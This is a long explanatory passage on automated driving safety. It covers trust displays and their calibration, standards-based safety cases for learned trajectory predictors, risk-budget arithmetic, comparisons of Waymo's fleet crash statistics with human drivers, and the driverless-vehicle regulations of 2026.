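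**A single confidence signal**, like the confused face, is quick to read and has the best evidence from takeovers, but it does not show which road user is the problem or what they might do. It suits a driver who can look up and judge the scene for themselves.

Words can give a reason, but they take time to read or hear. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared three levels of explanation, which help people perceive the situation, understand it, or anticipate what comes next. People trusted the car most with the second level, but these explanations also took more mental effort than no explanation, especially when they were only visual.

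Designers can also use passengers' ratings to adjust the display. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes an online study with 74 people over three days. For some of them, a program kept adjusting 16 features of the display to improve their ratings of trust, safety, workload and appearance. In that group, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 and mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20.

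The simulated car did not become more reliable over those three days. The program could hide other road users' predicted paths if people preferred the view without them. This may be reasonable, since the paper cites an earlier study in which showing these paths raised mental workload. A calmer ride is a reasonable goal for a passenger without controls, but a display tuned to maximise trust could be dangerous for a driver who may have to take over.

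### People outside the car

A pedestrian deciding whether to step into the road usually wants to know only whether the car will stop. *eHMI for All* (2026) is a virtual-reality study in which participants acted as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Displays on the outside of automated cars raised average trust from 2.97 to 3.72, but higher trust is an improvement only if the displays are right.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested whether the car should also show its uncertainty. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street at night in front of an automated car. In two versions, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car showed uncertainty by slowing, speeding up again and then stopping. People felt safer and trusted the car more when it displayed the number than when it showed uncertainty through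 its movement, and more when its confidence was high than when it was low.

The car braked smoothly whenever it showed a number and unevenly when it did not, so the smooth braking may explain much of the preference. Four people took the percentage for the battery level. Others took it for the car's certainty or its accuracy in detecting them, a difference that matters to someone about to cross.

One participant would cross when the screen showed 90% and wait when it showed 20%. If 90% were the true chance that the car would stop, one in ten such crossings would put the pedestrian in front of a car that keeps going. The experiment could not reveal this danger because the car always stopped. A car that is unsure whether someone will cross can slow down early and smoothly, which protects the pedestrian even if they never look at the screen.

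### Why a display cannot repair poor calibration

A display shows the predictor's probabilities even when they are wrong. If the software gives a 95% chance to events that happen 90% of the time, a viewer would need to track the outcomes of roughly 150 such forecasts to notice the difference reliably. Few drivers will do that, and the forecasts that matter most are rare.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people notice miscalibration in a much easier setting. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised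 the miscalibration.

The errors affected people's decisions. Misuse, or following wrong advice, rose from 28% with the calibrated AI to 41% with the overconfident one. The calibrated AI improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People rejected the underconfident AI's correct advice too often.

In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed the AI's miscalibration and gave feedback after every practice photo. About three-quarters of participants now recognised the miscalibration, and misuse of the overconfident AI fell. But people also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones, so their results did not significantly improve. Drivers would have less chance to learn than these participants, because feedback in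 traffic is seldom as prompt or clear, and a mistake can cause a crash.

Changing the display format does not help either. In the earlier merge example, the predictor gave every car the same chance of cutting in, although the risk was far higher near merges. The display would therefore look the same at a merge as on the open road, whether it used a number, a colour or a face.

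## The safety case: standards, targets and evidence for a predictor

None of the safeguards described so far is reliable enough alone, so a developer has to argue that together they make the car acceptably safe. Published standards describe what this safety case should cover, but as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the developer has to work out how to collect the evidence and why it is sufficient.

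### Which standard covers which failure

Suppose the predictor gives the car in the driveway a 2% chance of pulling out, although drivers there do so 30% of the time. If a faulty processor corrupted the output, this is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 applies. If every part worked as designed and the network had simply learned the wrong probability, ISO 21448 applies. Three further documents bear on the predictor:

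| Document | Subject | What the developer has to show about the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faulty electronics and software | Forecasts arrive on time and uncorrupted |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a function that works as built but is not good enough | The risk from wrong forecasts is acceptably low, including in situations nobody has thought of |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The requirements, training data and tests suit a learned component |
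| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of a whole automated driving system | The predictor's performance supports the claim about the car |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | The argument is complete and rests on evidence |

ISO 26262 rates each hazard partly by how easily the driver could avoid the harm, which doesn't apply to a car without a driver. Shinde and colleagues would add ratings for how reliably the car can reach a safe state by itself and how well other road users can anticipate its movements. The second rating matters at the driveway because the waiting driver is also predicting what the automated car will do. If the car slows and then speeds up again, that driver may already have decided to pull out.

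Under ISO 21448, the developer looks for weaknesses in the design, called functional insufficiencies, and for the triggering conditions that expose them. In Cruise's June 2022 crash, the insufficiency may have been that the predictor relied too heavily on the lane marking, and the triggering condition was a car travelling at 40 mph in a turn lane. The developer then tests the known scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and keeps checking after release whether the estimate of the remaining risk was right.

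A safety analysis of one component can leave the hardest problem to another component. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions*, apply ISO 21448 to a motorway planner. They assume that the planner receives a reliable six-second prediction for every object, with uncertainty intervals, and that all vehicles drive forwards. A pickup being towed backwards could violate both assumptions. The assumptions are reasonable for studying a planner, but the predictor's developer still has to show that the predictor can provide such predictions.

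### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

ISO 21448 also requires an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that the developer considers tolerable. The developer may justify this level by showing, for example, that the new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones, or that it has a positive risk balance, meaning that it prevents more harm than it causes. A positive balance for the whole car can hide a new danger. If a car prevents 100 crashes that drunk or distracted drivers would have caused but adds ten at driveways, the balance is strongly positive, but the driveway fault may be easy to fix.

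Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The brake is allowed at most one needless intervention in that distance, or fewer if the developer adds a safety factor. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires driving about three times the resulting distance without a needless intervention.

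For automated driving, the same calculation gives distances too long to drive before release. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the distance and found gaps or other serious weaknesses in all of them, and none could fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which covers cars whose drivers may look away until the system prompts them to take over. The draft suggests about as much test driving for these cars as for those whose drivers must watch the road throughout. That distance is feasible, but a driver who is looking away is a much weaker backup, so the same distance leaves more of the risk untested.

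### AMLAS and the SMIRK example

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. The developer defines the component's role in the system and the scope of the argument.
2. Engineers turn the safety requirements on the whole system into requirements on the network.
3. They specify what data these requirements call for, and collect separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
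4. They train the network and use the internal tests to see whether it meets the requirements.
5. They test it again on verification data that has had no influence on training.
6. They install it in the full system and test that system in its operational design domain.

Each stage ends with its own argument, and the process produces 34 items of evidence. Borg and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images and also checks for inputs unlike the training data. Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case so that other researchers could examine and reuse it. The safety case was large even though they had kept the operational design domain as small as they could.

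Two of their lessons apply directly to predictors. The first is that simulated data is an especially weak source of negative examples, which for SMIRK are scenes without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the harmless objects someone put into it, whereas a real street is full of things a network might mistake for a person. For a predictor, the negative examples are drivers who creep forward and then wait, and simulated drivers do this only for the reasons the programmer gave them.

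Choosing the score used to select between trained networks is also a safety decision. A team that picks the predictor with the smallest distance error is treating the predictor's probabilities as irrelevant, perhaps without noticing.

SMIRK is easier to assure than an intent predictor because an image either contains a pedestrian or does not, so engineers can mark each output as right or wrong. A single outcome cannot show whether a 5% forecast was right. The requirement set in the second stage therefore has to be statistical, and engineers need enough similar scenes to test it in the fifth.

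### A sample argument for the driveway

The argument below concerns the hazard Zoox reported after its Las Vegas crash. It uses the costs from the earlier planning example, in which the planner steers behind the other car only if that car's probability of pulling out is above 99.5%.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The automated car steers into the space behind a car that it expects to pull out, and that car stops | Hazard analysis, crash reports, near misses |
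| Requirement on the predictor | After a forecast above 99.5%, the other car stops in fewer than 1 in 200 cases | The planner's costs, which set the threshold |
| Data | The recordings cover the driveways, speeds and vehicles in the operational design domain, with tracks from the car's own perception | Counts for each kind of scene, including cars that waited |
| Calibration by manoeuvre | Stated and observed frequencies agree separately for stopping, joining the near lane and crossing to the far lane | Reliability diagrams for each manoeuvre, from recordings not used in training |
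| Monitor | The planner stops relying on confident forecasts when the scene is unfamiliar or recent forecasts were poor | Tests on kinds of scene removed from the training data |
| Independent check | The car never follows a path that is unsafe if the other car stops | Proof under stated limits, track tests |
| Field monitoring | The developer notices if the other car stops more often than 1 in 200 times | Counts from the whole fleet after release |

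The test calculated earlier, about 600 confident forecasts without a single stop, is hard to pass, even though the requirement on the predictor looks modest. A predictor with a true rate of exactly 1 stop in 200 confident forecasts would pass only 5% of the time, and even one with a tenth of that rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects a few stops has to collect more cases.

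The rows also depend on one another. If engineers lower the penalty the planner assigns to a collision, it will start steering at a lower probability, and the evidence for forecasts above 99.5% will no longer cover what the car does. If they make the car approach driveways more slowly, other drivers may pull out more often, which would make the recordings out of date. A safety case therefore has to record which changes invalidate which evidence.

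Field monitoring can reveal errors that never lead to a crash. Suppose the fleet produces 2,000 confident forecasts in a month. At the permitted rate, about ten of the cars would stop. If 20 stop, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten gives 20 or more only once in about 290 months. The developer can then withdraw the steering manoeuvre before anyone is hurt, but only if the software records the forecasts and their outcomes.

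### Splitting the target, and the shared cause that breaks it

The developer starts with a safety target for the whole car and uses it to decide how good each part must be. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its service areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose a developer aims for a fifth of that rate and allots 1% of the target to this one hazard. That permits one such crash in about 130 million miles. If the car meets a vehicle creeping out of a driveway every ten miles, the limit is one crash in about 13 million encounters.

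The developer might divide this among the parts as follows, using invented but plausible figures:

| Step towards the collision | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| The predictor gives pulling out more than 99.5% | 1 in 100 |
| The other car stops | 1 in 200 |
| The monitor raises no alarm | 4 in 5 |
| The check approves the path | 1 in 1,000 |
| All four | 1 in 25 million |

The result is better than the limit, even on the cautious assumption that every approved path leads to an injury. The monitor contributes very little, since the result without it would still be 1 in 20 million. Its figure is similar to that of the detector in the earlier example, which flagged 19% of unfamiliar scenes. The monitor is more useful for detecting lasting changes, such as a move to a new city where the 1 in 200 figure no longer holds.

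Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the developer measures each one in cases that got past the earlier steps. The check may approve 1 in 1,000 dangerous paths overall but a much larger share of those that follow a wrong forecast. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the other car stops, the perception system places it too far forward, so the space behind it looks free. The planner and the check both use this position, so the check approves the path every time. Its overall failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90, and the crash rate rises to 1 in 2.3 million encounters, nearly six times the limit.

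To stay within the limit, the shared error must occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,100 of these cases. To show this by the rule of three, the developer would have to examine about 3,400 cases and find no such error. On the figures above, another car stops after a confident forecast once in 20,000 encounters, so collecting that many cases would take about 680 million miles of driving, two and a half times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

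A developer could feasibly stage 3,400 trials on a test track instead, but the track may lack the hedges, low sun and unusual vehicles that cause the shared error. Giving the check its own sensors, as described earlier, would address the cause more directly.

### What fleet crash statistics add

Crash statistics measure the combined result of all the parts, including any shared failures that the safety case overlooked. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared crashes over about 50 million of these miles, up to the end of 2024. It was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo.

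| Comparison | Waymo's cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes a reasonable person would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the same areas. The 68% is based on only 64 crashes, but its 95% interval is 60% to 75%. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's own mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, although Teoh and colleagues read the reports themselves to judge which crashes were serious enough to count.

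The size of the benefit depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Both corrections are sensible, but they greatly affect the result. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%. They found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

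Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues stress that a crash rate below these benchmarks does not make a car "safe", and that their results may not apply to other companies or new cities. No other company publishes enough mileage data for a similar comparison.

The statistics are much weaker evidence about the predictor. A car with a poor predictor can have few crashes if its planner is cautious, and a crash count can't separate the effects of the two. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes in Waymo's data, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, though with 13 crashes this may be chance. So there is no sign that needless braking makes rear-end collisions more common than among human drivers, but neither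 source shows how many of them followed a prediction of something that never happened.

A new software version is even harder to judge. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would need about 15 million miles with it to have an 84% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. By then there would have been about ten extra injury crashes. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes, which are far rarer, would take roughly 900 million miles.

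A fault confined to one kind of scene can take even longer to detect. If driveway collisions caused 1% of injury crashes and became ten times as frequent, the total would rise by only 9%. Detecting that rise from the total alone would take more than a billion miles of driving. Waymo says that it evaluates every release before deployment, and that it uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough. That is the right approach, but it means that the public crash record cannot replace the evidence in the safety case.

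### Checking whether a fix worked

A serious fault can be absent from crash statistics. After a change to its predictor in August 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company reported no collisions, so the fault would not have changed its crash rate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school district documented 19 violations, one while a student was crossing.

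Waymo said it had installed the fix in all affected cars by mid-November 2025. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo's stated completion date. Their timing is good evidence that the fix was incomplete or that another fault had a similar effect, but the fix may still have reduced the incident rate. The cars had run the faulty release for about 12 weeks before the fix, and almost a year had passed since, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if it had halved the rate.

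To find out, Waymo or NHTSA would have to divide the violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars met, before and after the fix. If the safety case claimed fewer than one violation in 10,000 encounters, supporting it would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation. Replaying recorded encounters with the new software is much quicker, and can catch a fix that fails in the known cases. It is less useful when the new software changes the car's behaviour in a way that the children, drivers or bus would have reacted to.

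### Systems without a separate predictor

The second row of the sample argument cannot apply to a driving system without a separate predictor, because there is no separate forecast to assess. The developer has to place the requirement on the car's behaviour instead, for example that it never steers into a space that is free only if another car keeps moving. The developer can still use closed-loop tests, fleet statistics and an independent check. The check needs the positions of other road users, which the network may not output, so the developer may have to add a separate perception system. This costs more but makes the network and the check less likely to share errors.

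The developer can also train the network to output forecasts of what other road users will do alongside its plan, and test the calibration of those forecasts in the usual way. Good forecasts do not prove that the plan uses them, because the network could correctly forecast that a car will pull out and still plan to drive on. One test is to change the scene in a simulator so that the forecast changes, then see whether the plan changes too. Jeon and colleagues tested a similar link by editing a network's internal vectors.

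A different approach is to predict whether the car will stay safe, without forecasting anyone's path. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses the most recent camera images to estimate the probability that the car will still be on the track a given number of frames later. It compares a design that outputs this probability directly with one that first predicts what the camera will see and then classifies that future as safe or unsafe. The result is calibrated with conformal prediction.

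In tests on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart and small physical racing cars, predicting future images before judging safety worked better over long horizons. Calibrated probabilities were also easier to predict than a safe-or-unsafe verdict. These results are encouraging for a monitor, but whether a car leaves a track depends mainly on its own steering. A road version would have to learn, implicitly, whether the driver in the driveway is about to pull out, and would face the same shortage of rare examples as an ordinary predictor. It could also be well calibrated on average but wrong at driveways.

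### The law in December 2026

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, under which authorities approve vehicles, and a Global Technical Regulation for countries with other systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the technical regulation. Manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case for the whole driving task, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), cars must also store data about automated driving.

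In a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This suits a predictor, because no short list of tests can cover its errors. It also makes the result depend on whether the assessor can spot a pooled reliability diagram or a shared sensor.

The January draft required the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver in crash statistics. A careful driver would slow down for a car creeping out of a driveway, however likely it is to stop.

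The technical regulation has no direct legal force. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country has to put it into effect through its own rulemaking. Xinhua lists the EU, the UK, the US, China, Japan and Canada among those that have endorsed it.

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Supporting that from road data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 450 million miles at an average of 15 mph. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

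US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which assume a human driver. NHTSA is developing requirements for how automated cars behave, and aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" a car needs and how to test them. The agency wants objective standards, so that manufacturers can be certain whether a vehicle complies. It has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive.

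Objective tests work well where the right response is known, as with a stopped school bus, but less well for an uncertain forecast. A car could pass a driveway test by braking hard for every vehicle it detects, and a few dozen runs are too few to show whether events the predictor rates at 1% happen 1% or 5% of the time.
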